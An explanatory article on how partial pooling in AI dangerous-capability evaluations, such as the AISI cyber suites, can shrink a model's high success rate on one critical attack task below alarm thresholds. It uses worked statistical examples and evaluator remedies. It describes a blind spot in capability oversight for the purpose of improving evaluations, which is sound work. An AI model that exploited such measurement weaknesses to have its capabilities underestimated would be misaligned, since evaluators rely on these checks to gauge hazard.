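# How pooling results across tasks can hide one dangerous AI capability

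## What does it mean to pool results across tasks, and why do evaluators do it?

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating many related quantities at once. Each estimate uses its own data and, to some degree, the data for all the others, so every estimate moves toward the group average. Statisticians have long used the method on schools, hospitals and baseball players. More recently, people who test AI models have started using it because they tend to have many tasks and very few results on each.

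Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can make an individual estimate worse. Suppose a model fails at nearly every task but succeeds at one. Partial pooling treats part of that success as noise and lowers the estimate for that task. Masking occurs when the model really is good at the task but the lowered estimate falls below the level that would have raised concern, so evaluators may miss a dangerous ability.

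### Many tasks, few attempts

A dangerous-capability suite is a set of tasks that evaluators choose to show whether an AI model could help cause a particular kind of serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has one for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the suite's many narrow tasks, such as exploiting a weakness in a website, and its two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. An attempt is one independent run of the model on one task, which the evaluator scores as success or failure. Because the model's behaviour is partly random, it can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. The critical task is the one whose success matters most for the hazard.

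Evaluators rarely make many attempts per task. AISI ran its ranges ten times per model, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another benchmark of simulated attacks, reports success over three tries. This is mainly because of cost. The tasks are agentic, meaning that the model works alone through a long series of steps, and every step uses tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that developers charge for. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task.

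A single attempt at a task can be cheap, but repeating it many times across many tasks is expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the average run cost AISI around $10. Some benchmarks cost more. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, mention hundreds of dollars for a single task. Estimating a true success rate of 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 attempts. At $10 each, that is $3,700 per task, or close to $290,000 for a suite of 78 tasks, and evaluators may have to repeat the tests next month if the developer sends a new version of the model. Shorter attempts would cost less, but models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that its own samples were too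 small to estimate true success rates precisely.

Ten attempts at a task give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. In the May 2026 results, a newer version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. This range is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The observed rate is 60%, but the exact 95% interval for the true rate (calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time) runs from roughly 26% to 88%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations and found this exact one wider than necessary. The two kinds it recommends instead both give about 31% to 83% here, which is still very wide. An earlier version of the same model had completed the range in 3 of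 10 attempts, with an exact interval of 7% to 65%. The two versions' exact intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from this task alone whether the newer version is better at it.

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task may still have a true success rate of up to 31%, according to the exact interval. The usual textbook formula gives an interval of zero width in that case, which wrongly implies that the true rate is exactly zero.

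### Three ways to treat the results

Take a toy suite of four tasks, with ten attempts on each.

| Task | Successes | Each task alone | All attempts together | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 2 of 10 | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 3 of 10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 6 of 10 | 60% | 30% | 45% |

With no pooling, evaluators estimate each task separately and get the observed rates, each with a wide interval because it rests on only ten attempts. With complete pooling, they combine all the tasks, which gives 12 successes in 40 attempts and an estimate of 30% for every task. That estimate is steadier, but it is right only if all four tasks have the same true success rate, which is implausible for a real suite.

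Partial pooling lies in between. In the table, it adds ten attempts to each task's record at the group's 30% success rate, or three successes and seven failures. Task D's estimate falls from 60% to (6 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 45%, and task A's rises from 10% to 20%. This movement from the observed rate toward the group average is called shrinkage.

How much ten extra attempts count depends on an assumption about how much the tasks differ. A prior is a probability distribution that expresses what an analyst thinks about an unknown quantity before seeing the data, and the posterior is the updated distribution after taking the data into account. In partial pooling, the prior for each task is the population distribution, from which the statistical model assumes all the tasks' true success rates are drawn. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu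 (2026) give a simple case in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, so the population mean is 35%. They point out that such a distribution describes how tasks differ from one another, not how unsure anyone is about a given task.

The between-task standard deviation measures how widely the true rates spread around their mean. It is 26 percentage points in Milletarì and Kundu's example and 14 points in the partial pooling column above. Assuming a smaller spread makes the shrinkage stronger, which changes the results considerably. With a spread of 26 points, the group would count as only two extra attempts and the estimate for task D would be 55%, while with a spread of 7 points, the group would count as forty and the estimate would be 36%.

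Analysts usually estimate the spread from the same results as the group mean, using a hierarchical or multilevel model, rather than setting it by hand. If the observed rates differ by much more than chance would produce, the estimated spread is large and each task's estimate stays close to its own observed rate.

Many of these models work with logits instead of percentages. The logit of a success rate *p* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A rate of 50% has logit 0, 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6. The scale has no floor or ceiling, so an analyst can use an ordinary bell curve as the population distribution without getting success rates below zero. It also stretches differences near the ends. The step from 1% to 10% is 2.4, whereas the step from 50% to 59% is less than 0.4. On this scale, the two simpler methods are the extreme cases of partial pooling. A tutorial from the developers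 of Stan, a programming language for such models, describes these extremes in terms of the population variance (the square of the standard deviation), which is infinite for no pooling and zero for complete pooling.

### Exchangeability

Letting the failures on task A count against task D needs some justification. The usual one is exchangeability. The tasks in a suite are exchangeable for an analyst if, before any results come in, swapping their labels would change nothing in what the analyst expects of them. In the formal definition that Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives, the joint probability distribution stays the same under every reordering π. For the true success rates θ of *m* tasks:

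$$p(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m) = p(\theta_{\pi(1)}, \dots, \theta_{\pi(m)})$$

Treating tasks as exchangeable is a judgement about what the analyst knows, and it doesn't require the tasks to be equal. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected in 1972, asking whether anyone could realistically use an exchangeable prior for schools when records showed that schools differ widely. The essay *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) answers that he had confused "exchangeable" with "identical". An analyst can be sure that the tasks differ and still have no idea beforehand which will be easy. If the analyst does know something relevant, such as how long each task takes a human, the model can include it, and the judgement of exchangeability then applies to the remaining differences.

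Success rates can be exchangeable without being independent. An analyst who sees a model fail at three hacking tasks will normally lower their estimate of its success rate on the fourth. If the rates were independent, the results on tasks A, B and C would carry no information about task D, and there would be no reason to pool.

By de Finetti's theorem, quantities that remain exchangeable however many more of them one adds behave exactly as if someone had first picked a distribution, unknown to the analyst, and then drawn each quantity from it independently. For success rates that hidden distribution is the population distribution, and because the analyst has to learn about it from the results, every task's results bear on every other task's estimate. In symbols, with φ standing for the unknown features of the population, such as its mean and spread:

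$$p(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(\theta_i \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

The theorem guarantees only that a common population distribution exists. Bernardo stresses that it never determines the prior and in general doesn't determine the form of the model either. The bell curve on the logit scale that Pilditch (2026) uses for an evaluation tool in *Knowing When to Stop* is therefore an additional choice, and someone who accepts exchangeability could reject it. The theorem also assumes an open-ended supply of similar tasks, of which the suite contains a few. Milletarì and Kundu treat the common population as a modelling assumption that a benchmark's construction doesn't guarantee, and they note that deliberately selected tasks may need a different model.

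### What evaluators gain

The strongest argument for pooling is that it reduces total error. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, illustrate this with scores for how well heart-bypass patients did at ten New York hospitals. They scale the scores so that the state average is 0 and each score's random error has a standard deviation of 1. The squared scores add up to 11.62. If all ten hospitals were equally good, chance alone would produce a sum of about 10, so most of the spread could well be noise. A formula that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961 moves each score (10 − 2) / 11.62, or 69%, of the way to the state average. The best hospital's score falls from 2.05 to 0.64, and the estimated total squared error over the ten hospitals falls from 10 to about 4.5.

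Nobody knows the true quality of those hospitals, so that figure is itself an estimate. Baseball allows a check because later results can be compared with the forecasts. The Stan tutorial reproduces a data set with the hits of 18 players in their first 45 turns at bat in 1970 and their record over the rest of the season. The players' early rates are poor forecasts of their later ones. Shrinking the early rates toward the group average of 27% with the James–Stein formula removes about two thirds of the total squared error. Forecasting 27% for every player does nearly as well, which shows how noisy a rate based on 45 turns is. The gain is uneven across players. Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the group, hit 40% early on and 35% over the rest of the season. The formula forecast 29% for him, so it missed by about as much as his early rate did.

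Pooling is attractive for AI evaluations because it gives usable estimates where separate ones are nearly worthless. Luettgau and colleagues designed their HiBayES framework with evaluations of fewer than 20 data points in mind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made a similar case for mixed models, which belong to the same family. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) covers 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. Mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods for how a language model would do on the wider population of similar questions. This holds when the statistical model fits the data, and NIST says few AI evaluators use the technique so far.

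Pooling also helps evaluators avoid reading too much into the best of many scores, because the highest of several noisy results is probably due partly to luck.

A common worry is that pooling combines unrelated quantities. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* reasonably replies that unrelated quantities will probably lie far apart, so the estimated spread will be large and there will be little shrinkage. But this safeguard depends on the spread of the whole group, and a single unusual task among many ordinary ones may not widen it by much.

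Morris and Lysy note that the James–Stein improvement is for the total error and cannot hold for every hospital separately, whatever the true values are. Smaller errors for some hospitals come with larger errors for others. The total also gives each hospital's error the same weight, and Morris and Lysy doubt that hospital administrators would agree to that. In a dangerous-capability suite, equal weights would mean that a mistake about the critical task counts no more than a mistake about the easiest one.

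## How does pooling make one high score disappear, and when is the effect strong?

### The shrinkage formula

How far pooling lowers a high score depends on two variances. In the simplest version, the normal model, each task's observed result *y* scatters around its true value θ in a bell curve with variance *V*. This is the sampling variance, and it gets smaller as the number of attempts grows. The true values of all the tasks scatter around a group mean μ in a second bell curve with variance *A*, the square of the between-task standard deviation. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves, so the posterior for θ is proportional to

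$$\exp\left[-\frac{(y-\theta)^2}{2V}-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2A}\right]$$

Collecting the terms in θ gives a third bell curve. Its centre is an average of *y* and μ, in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{y/V+\mu/A}{1/V+1/A}=(1-B)\,y+B\,\mu,\qquad B=\frac{V}{V+A}$$

The shrinkage factor *B* is close to 1 when the results are noisy or the tasks are similar, and close to 0 when each task has many attempts or the tasks differ widely.

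The observed result minus the pooled estimate is *B*(*y* − μ), so pooling pulls each result toward the mean in proportion to its distance from it. Among the ten New York hospitals that Morris and Lysy use, where *B* is 0.69, pooling lowers a score of 0.57 by 0.39 and the best score by 1.41. The result farthest from the mean moves the most, whether it is there because of luck or real quality.

For counts of successes, an analyst can replace the second bell curve with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *s* successes in *n* attempts it becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *n* − *s*), so the estimate is

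$$\hat\theta=\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}=(1-B)\,\frac{s}{n}+B\,\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad B=\frac{a+b}{a+b+n}$$

This is the same weighted average, and *B* is still *V*/(*V* + *A*) if *V* is the sampling variance averaged over the population of tasks. In effect, the analyst adds *a* successes and *b* failures to every task's record, as in the toy suite of four tasks. Morris and Lysy point out that estimates shrink linearly like this in a family of models when the prior has the matching mathematical form.

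### A suite with one high score

Suppose a model attempts each of twelve tasks ten times. It fails every attempt at nine tasks, succeeds once at each of two others, and succeeds six times at the critical task, for a total of 8 successes in 120 attempts, or 6.7%. Suppose also that the analysts chose Beta(1, 14) as the population distribution before the test, perhaps because an older model had failed at almost everything. This distribution has a mean of 1/15, also 6.7%, and a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The group then counts as 15 attempts with one success, so *B* is 15/(15 + 10), or 0.6.

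| Tasks | Observed rate | Distance from the mean | Change (0.6 × distance) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks, 0 of 10 | 0% | −6.7 points | +4 points | 4% |
| Two tasks, 1 of 10 | 10% | +3.3 points | −2 points | 8% |
| Critical task, 6 of 10 | 60% | +53.3 points | −32 points | 28% |

The estimate for the critical task is (1 + 6) / (15 + 10) = 28%, less than half the observed rate. The posterior is Beta(7, 18), and its central 95% interval runs from 13% to 47%.

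Suppose a true success rate above 50% would alarm the evaluators. For a beta posterior with whole numbers *a* and *b*, the probability of such a rate equals the chance of at most *a* − 1 heads in *a* + *b* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For the pooled posterior, Beta(7, 18), that means at most 6 heads in 24 tosses, which happens in 190,051 of 16,777,216 cases, or 1.1%. Without pooling, an analyst might start from a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The same ten attempts then give a posterior of Beta(7, 5), and the probability is the chance of at most 6 heads in 11 tosses, which is 1,486 in 2,048, or 73%.

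The gap comes from how the population distribution treats untested tasks. Under Beta(1, 14), the probability that a task's true rate exceeds 50% is 0.5 to the power of 14, or 1 in 16,384. Six successes in ten are strong evidence and raise that probability almost two hundredfold, but it started so low that it only reaches 1.1%. If the population distribution is right, this conclusion is correct, because tasks with such high rates are so rare that a lucky run on a task with a lower rate is the better explanation. If the critical task doesn't belong to that population and its true rate is high, the calculation treats that rate as almost impossible before the test begins.

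Even a perfect score of ten successes in ten attempts wouldn't change the conclusion. The estimate would be 11/25, or 44%, with a 27% probability that the true rate is above 50%. At an observed success rate of 60%, the evaluators would need 65 attempts (39 successes) for the estimate to reach 50%.

Whether the lower estimate masks the capability depends on the level of concern. If the evaluators had set that level at 25%, the pooled estimate of 28% would still have exceeded it, though the posterior probability that the true rate is above 25% would be only 61%. Shrinkage is therefore less of a problem for a suite in which any real chance of success is alarming than for one with a high threshold.

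The same prior is useful when the model does badly on the critical task. Suppose it had scored 0 of 10. For a Beta(1, *b*) posterior, the probability that the true rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*) to the power of *b*. With the flat prior *b* is 11, and setting (1 − *x*)¹¹ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 24%. (This bound is one-sided, which is why it is lower than the 31% of the two-sided exact interval.) With pooling *b* is 24, and the bound falls to 12%. To get that bound from the critical task alone, the evaluators would need 23 failures in a row. Pooling has in effect supplied 13 of them from the other tasks, which saves many trials if the tasks are alike, but the 12% bound isn't justified if they differ.

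Models that use a bell curve on the logit scale behave in much the same way. Suppose the curve is centred at a logit of −3, a success rate of 4.7%, and the between-task standard deviation is 1. The most probable logit for a task with 6 successes in 10 then corresponds to a rate of about 36%. Halving the standard deviation, a number that many readers of an evaluation would never notice, lowers that rate to about 14%.

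### What happens when the data set the spread

Pooling lowers a high score most when analysts fix the population distribution in advance. If they estimate the spread from the suite itself, the high score makes the tasks look more different from one another, so pooling lowers it somewhat less.

The method of moments shows this by hand. It looks for the spread at which the model would predict as much variation as the data contain. The twelve observed rates have a variance of 0.0297 (the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.3267, and dividing by 11 gives the variance). If every task had the same true rate of 6.7%, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.067 × 0.933 / 10, or 0.0062. The observed variance is 4.77 times as large. With a beta population worth *K* attempts, the model predicts that this ratio equals

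$$1+\frac{n-1}{K+1}$$

With *n* = 10, the fraction 9/(*K* + 1) must equal 3.77, so *K* is about 1.4. The group average now has the weight of 1.4 attempts instead of 15, and *B* drops from 0.6 to 0.12. The estimate for the critical task is therefore 0.88 × 60% + 0.12 × 6.7%, or about 54%. The posterior probability that the true rate is above 50% is now about 60%, so pooling no longer hides the high score.

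The other eleven tasks share the same *B*, so they lose most of the steadying effect that the analysts wanted from pooling. A task with one success in ten now has an estimate of 9.6%, compared with 8% under the fixed prior. Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, describe the same problem with James–Stein estimation in general. It does badly on quantities far from most of the others, and these outliers also reduce the overall gain.

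The protection gets weaker as the suite grows. In a suite of 60 tasks, suppose 48 score 0 of 10, eleven score 1 of 10 and the critical task again scores 6 of 10. The mean is 17/600, or 2.8%. The variance of the observed rates is 0.00715, and chance alone would produce 0.00275, so the ratio is 2.60 and *K* is about 4.6. The estimate for the critical task falls to 42%, and the probability that its true rate exceeds 50% is about 26%. With 300 tasks in similar proportions (243 at 0 of 10, 56 at 1 of 10 and one at 6 of 10), the estimate falls to 17%. The evidence about the critical task is the same in all three suites, and only the number of other tasks at which the model fails changes.

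| Suite | How the analysts set the spread | Spread | Group counts as | Estimate for the critical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks | Fixed in advance | 6 points | 15 attempts | 28% |
| 12 tasks | Estimated from all 12 | 16 points | 1.4 attempts | 54% |
| 60 tasks | Estimated from all 60 | 7 points | 4.6 attempts | 42% |
| 300 tasks | Estimated from all 300 | 3 points | 28 attempts | 17% |
| 12 tasks | Estimated from the other 11 | 0 points | No limit | 2% |

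The last row covers an analyst who estimates the population from the ordinary tasks only and then applies it to the critical one. The eleven ordinary tasks vary slightly less than chance would predict, so the estimated spread is zero, *B* is 1, and the critical task gets the average of the others, 1.8%, regardless of its own six successes. An analyst who had all twelve results would not do this deliberately, but calibrating the spread on an earlier suite, or on an earlier model that failed every task, is close to doing so. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* notes that the standard formula includes each case's own result when estimating the population, which makes the estimate for that case more accurate.

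Why a larger suite weakens the protection is easiest to see in the normal model. Srinath and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators*, give an approximation for large groups in which the shrinkage depends on two totals: the squared distances of the true values from the target, and the sampling variance of all the results together. Suppose that all of *k* tasks sit at the group mean except one, which lies *d* standard errors away (a standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, the square root of *V*). The approximation then becomes

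$$B\approx\frac{k}{k+d^2},\qquad \text{pull}=B\,d\approx\frac{k\,d}{k+d^2}\ \text{standard errors}$$

The outlier contributes *d*² once, while each additional ordinary task adds another unit of noise. With *k* tasks, the outlier must lie at least √*k* standard errors from the mean to keep at least half of that distance after pooling. That is about 3.5 standard errors with 12 tasks, 7.7 with 60 and 17 with 300.

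The formula also shows that estimating the spread doesn't protect a moderately high score very well. With a fixed *B*, the pull keeps growing with distance. With an estimated *B*, the pull grows until *d* equals √*k* and then declines, because a very distant score widens the estimated spread so much that it is hardly pulled.

Suppose the model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the critical task, as the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview did on AISI's simulated corporate network. In the twelve-task suite, with the spread estimated from the data, pooling would lower the estimate from 30% to 19%. That is a loss of 11 points, compared with 6 points when the task's score is 60%. In the 60-task suite, the estimate would be 8%. A very high score in a small suite widens the spread enough to limit this loss, which is the usual reassurance about unusual tasks. But the reassurance fails when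 a model has just begun to succeed at the critical task, which is when evaluators would most want to know.

### Few attempts make it worse

A task with few attempts has a large sampling variance and so a large *B*. With the fixed prior, 3 successes in 5 attempts would give an estimate of 20%, 6 in 10 would give 28%, and 60 in 100 would give 53%. When the analysts estimate the spread, more attempts on every task help in two ways. They make the critical task's own result more precise, and they make it clearer that the tasks really differ. If the observed rates in the 60-task suite came from 100 attempts per task, the estimate for the critical task would be 58%.

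Morris and Lysy's larger data set covers 31 hospitals that treated very different numbers of patients. One hospital lost 3 of 67 heart-bypass patients within a month of surgery, and another lost 12 of 274. Their death rates are almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.4%, and both score about 2 points below the state average. Pooling moves the larger hospital's score 77% of the way to the average, to −0.46, and the smaller one's 93% of the way, to −0.15. The smaller hospital's nearly average score may well be the better estimate, since 3 deaths in 67 patients are weak evidence of bad care. But if that hospital were dangerous, pooling would be slow to show it.

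The same trade-off occurs in disease mapping. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011), a thesis on estimating many related quantities, cites Gelman and Price (1999), who found that shrinkage especially affects areas with few expected cases. Those areas correspond to tasks with few attempts.

A single estimate also omits some information that the full posterior contains. If analysts treat the spread as unknown and account for that uncertainty, the intervals for extreme results become wider than those for ordinary ones. Morris and Lysy do this for their ten hospitals of similar size, using a refinement of the James–Stein method that shrinks by 57% instead of 69%. The posterior standard deviation is 0.66 for a hospital near the average and 0.79 for the best one. The best hospital's estimate is 0.88, and plus or minus 1.96 standard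 deviations gives a range of about −0.7 to 2.4, which still includes its original score of 2.05.

This works only if the statistical model lets the spread vary. In the example, the fixed prior gives an interval of 13% to 47%, which is narrower than the 31% to 83% for the task alone and excludes the observed rate. A prior that lets the spread vary but keeps it close to a small value will give nearly the same result. Pooling is therefore most likely to mask the critical task when the analysts fix the spread or constrain it tightly, when the suite has many tasks that the AI fails, and when each task has few attempts. Dangerous-capability suites often have the last two features, so the analysts' treatment of the spread matters a great deal.

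### Why the James–Stein guarantee does not help

James and Stein proved that, for at least three quantities measured with normal errors of equal variance, their pooling formula has a lower expected total squared error than the separate results, whatever the true values are. The quantities don't need to be similar or even related, so someone could argue that pooling is safe even for a suite with a strange task in it.

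But the guarantee covers only the total error, and the estimate for a single member of the group can get much worse. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows this in a simulation of ten quantities. Nine have true values between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth has a true value of 4. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the James–Stein formula reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. The error fell for each of the first nine quantities, and their combined error fell from 9.04 to 6.09. For the tenth, the error nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04. The chapter calls this kind of effect the "tyranny of the majority" and says that concern about it helps explain why statisticians still use separate estimates so widely.

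Pooling can add more error to a single estimate as the group grows. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, report that the expected squared error for one component can be as much as *k*/4 times what it would be without pooling. The pull formula above gives the same figure, since the pull is largest when *d* equals √*k*, and its square is then (√*k*/2)², or *k*/4, in squared standard errors. In the worst case, the squared error is about 3 times the unpooled figure for a suite of 12 tasks and about 15 times for 60 tasks. Efron and Morris put the maximum at 4.60 for their example of 18 baseball players, which deliberately included Roberto Clemente to test the method on an extreme case. They also describe a method called limited translation, which caps how far any estimate can move and lowers the maximum to 1.52.

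A better pooling formula cannot remove this drawback altogether. Morris and Lysy explain that, for a single quantity, no estimator has a lower expected squared error than the observed result for every possible true value. An estimator that does better when the true value is near the group must do worse for some other true values.

In the ten-hospital example, pooling seems to have made the estimates worse for the best and worst hospitals, the two that an inspector would most want to know about. Morris and Lysy estimate the expected squared error for each hospital under the refined method, on a scale where the separate results have an error of 1. The estimated error is 1.63 for the best hospital, 1.80 for the worst, and between −0.14 and 0.38 for the other eight. These single-hospital estimates are unbiased but noisy, and they can be negative even though a real squared error can't, which Morris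 and Lysy call a drawback of the calculation.

Morris and Lysy, however, prefer to judge the method by its average performance over hospitals drawn from the population distribution. By that standard, pooling improves the estimate for every hospital, including the extreme ones. The expected squared error for the best hospital is 0.63 when averaged over the values its true quality might have had, and 1.63 when that quality is taken as given. The first figure is the right one if the hospital is an ordinary draw from the same population as the rest and its score is extreme partly by chance. The average is not very informative for a hospital that was never part of that population. Which figure applies to the critical task therefore depends on whether that task belongs to the same population as the others, and no theorem about shrinkage can settle that.

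Even the guarantee for the total doesn't hold when the population distribution is fixed in advance. James and Stein's result depends on shrinking less when the data are widely scattered. Efron and Morris say this lets the rule avoid the gross errors that can follow when an analyst assumes the wrong spread.

If the critical task in the twelve-task suite has a true rate of 60% and the other eleven have true rates of 2%, the expected squared error without pooling is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024 for the critical task and 0.022 for the other eleven together. Pooling with Beta(1, 14) reduces the error for the eleven to 0.012 but raises the error for the critical task to 0.106. The average estimate for the critical task is 28%, and the squared shortfall of 32 points accounts for 0.102 of its error, with random error making up the rest. Pooling with the wrong fixed spread therefore more than doubles the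 total squared error, the measure used in James and Stein's theorem, from 0.046 to 0.118.

### Why the highest estimate is too low

Evaluators often want to know whether an AI model can do anything dangerous, so they care more about the highest score in a suite than about any task they could name beforehand. Treating the highest pooled estimate as the answer is a mistake, even if the statistical model is exactly right.

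The reason is that a set of posterior means is less spread out than the true values it estimates. In *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* this fact appears as the Ghosh–Louis theorem. Louis proved it for normal models in 1984, and Ghosh extended it to other distributions in 1992. For *m* tasks with true rates θ and data *y*, it states that

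$$E\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2\,\Big|\,y\right]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(E[\theta_i\mid y]-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}E[\theta_j\mid y]\right)^2$$

The left side is the expected variance among the true rates, and the right side is the variance among their estimates, the posterior means. The left side is larger unless the data determine exactly how the tasks differ, because it also includes the remaining uncertainty about each task, which the posterior means average out.

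In the normal model, the posterior means have an average variance of (1 − *B*)*A*, while the true values have a variance of *A*. When *B* is 0.6, the standard deviation of the posterior means is only 63% of the true one. Sampling error has the opposite effect on the raw results, inflating their standard deviation to 158% of the true one. In the twelve-task suite with the fixed prior, the standard deviation is 16.5 points for the observed rates and 6.6 points for the pooled estimates, while the model's posterior implies about 8 points for the true rates.

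The effect on the maximum can be much larger. Suppose the model fails all ten attempts at each of twelve tasks, and that Beta(1, 14) is the right population distribution. Each task then has the posterior Beta(1, 24) and an estimate of 4%, so the highest estimate is also 4%. But the true rates differ, and the expected value of the highest is about 12%. For each task, the probability of a true rate above 10% is 0.9 to the power of 24, or 8%, so the probability that at least one of the twelve exceeds 10% is 1 − 0.92¹², or about 63%. If a report gave the correct estimate of 4% for every task, most readers would still underestimate the model's highest success rate.

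The posterior means are still the best estimates if the aim is a small squared error for each quantity, but they can do poorly at ranking the quantities or showing how they are distributed, as Shen and Louis (1998) explain in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*. Taking the highest raw rate doesn't solve the problem, because on average it overshoots the true maximum. Morris and Lysy derive that result for the top hospital's score.

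One remedy, Louis's 1984 constrained Bayes method, multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by a common factor, so that the estimates' spread matches what the posterior implies for the true values. In the twelve-task suite with the fixed prior, that factor is 1.23, which raises the critical task's estimate from 28% to 33%. According to the thesis, the method matches only the mean and the variance, so it can describe a strongly skewed distribution poorly. A suite with many failures and one success is extremely skewed.

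An analyst can estimate the highest true rate more directly from the posterior by drawing a plausible true rate for every task, noting the highest, and repeating this thousands of times. For the suite with twelve complete failures, this gives the 12%. For the suite with six successes on the critical task, it gives about 28% if the population distribution is still Beta(1, 14), because that prior has already pulled down the posterior from which the critical task's rates are drawn.

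## Which assumptions of similarity fail in a dangerous-capability suite?

Analysts can judge whether the critical task belongs with the others before any results come in, because exchangeability has two consequences that they can check against what they know about the suite. All tasks must have the same expected success rate, and all pairs of tasks must be equally correlated:

$$E(\theta_i)=E(\theta_j),\qquad \operatorname{Corr}(\theta_i,\theta_j)=\rho\quad\text{for all } i\neq j$$

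If an analyst would bet at even odds that the model will do better on task A than on task B, they don't accept the assumption of equal expectations. If they would learn more about task B than about task C from a success on task A, they don't accept the assumption of equal correlations. These assumptions tend to fail in dangerous-capability suites because of how evaluators build them.

If the tasks aren't similar enough to pool, pooling makes the estimate for the critical task too low when the model does badly on the other tasks and too high when it does well on them.

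### Tasks that cover distinct bottlenecks

Someone planning a serious attack usually has to complete several difficult steps, and evaluators often design one task for each. A hacking suite might have one task on finding a weakness in a program, one on writing code that exploits it and one on avoiding detection. This covers the hazard with few tasks, but it means the evaluators have deliberately avoided tasks that resemble each other instead of sampling from a large supply of similar ones. A result on one task is therefore weaker evidence about the others than it would be in a random sample.

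Educational testing has models for this situation. In a cognitive diagnostic model, which Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, recommend that AI evaluators consider, each task requires a particular set of skills, and the model being tested either has a given skill or lacks it. In the strictest version, success normally requires all the skills on the task's list:

$$P(\text{success})=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if the model has every required skill}\\ g & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

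Here *s* is the probability of a slip and *g* is the probability of succeeding by a guess or a shortcut. If eleven tasks require one skill and the critical task requires another, failures on the eleven are evidence about the critical task only if the two skills tend to occur together.

Pooling then underestimates the critical task's success rate for a model that succeeds at that task but fails the other eleven, as in the twelve-task suite. It can just as easily produce the opposite error. Suppose the model succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at each of the eleven tasks and in none of 10 at the critical one. The average success rate is 82.5%, and if that average is given the weight of 15 attempts, the estimate for the critical task is about 50%. If that task is the one bottleneck that still stops an attacker, the pooled estimate raises a false alarm.

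### The label "critical"

Evaluators label some tasks "critical" before testing. This label doesn't conflict with exchangeability if it refers only to consequences, because a task can matter more for the hazard than the others without anyone expecting a different success rate on it.

Evaluators often call a task critical for reasons related to its difficulty. They may choose a complete attack because it comes closest to real harm, and such a task is usually harder than its parts. If the model fails it ten times and the other tasks average 40%, giving that average the weight of ten attempts raises the estimate from 0% to 20%, which is probably too high. In other cases, evaluators call a task critical because a previous model had begun to solve it. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so anyone who knew this had reason to expect a newer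 version to do at least as well. Shrinking the newer version's result toward the average for tasks that no model had solved would make the estimate too low.

### Known differences in difficulty, domain and tools

Before an AI model attempts a task, evaluators usually know roughly how long it takes a human, which field it belongs to and whether it needs a web browser, a debugger or a long memory. A statistical model that ignores this information treats a ten-minute exercise and a 20-hour attack as interchangeable.

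If a model succeeds in about 80% of attempts on six short tasks and 5% on six long ones, including the critical task, its overall average is 42.5%. If it then succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at the critical task, and the group average is given the weight of ten attempts, pooling with all the tasks gives an estimate of 31%. Pooling with only the long tasks gives 12.5%, so ignoring difficulty more than doubles the estimate. The error goes the other way if the critical task is easier for the model than the rest. For example, many tasks may need a browser that the evaluators' software handles badly, while the critical task needs only text. Failures caused by the browser problems then lower the estimate for a task that doesn't use a browser.

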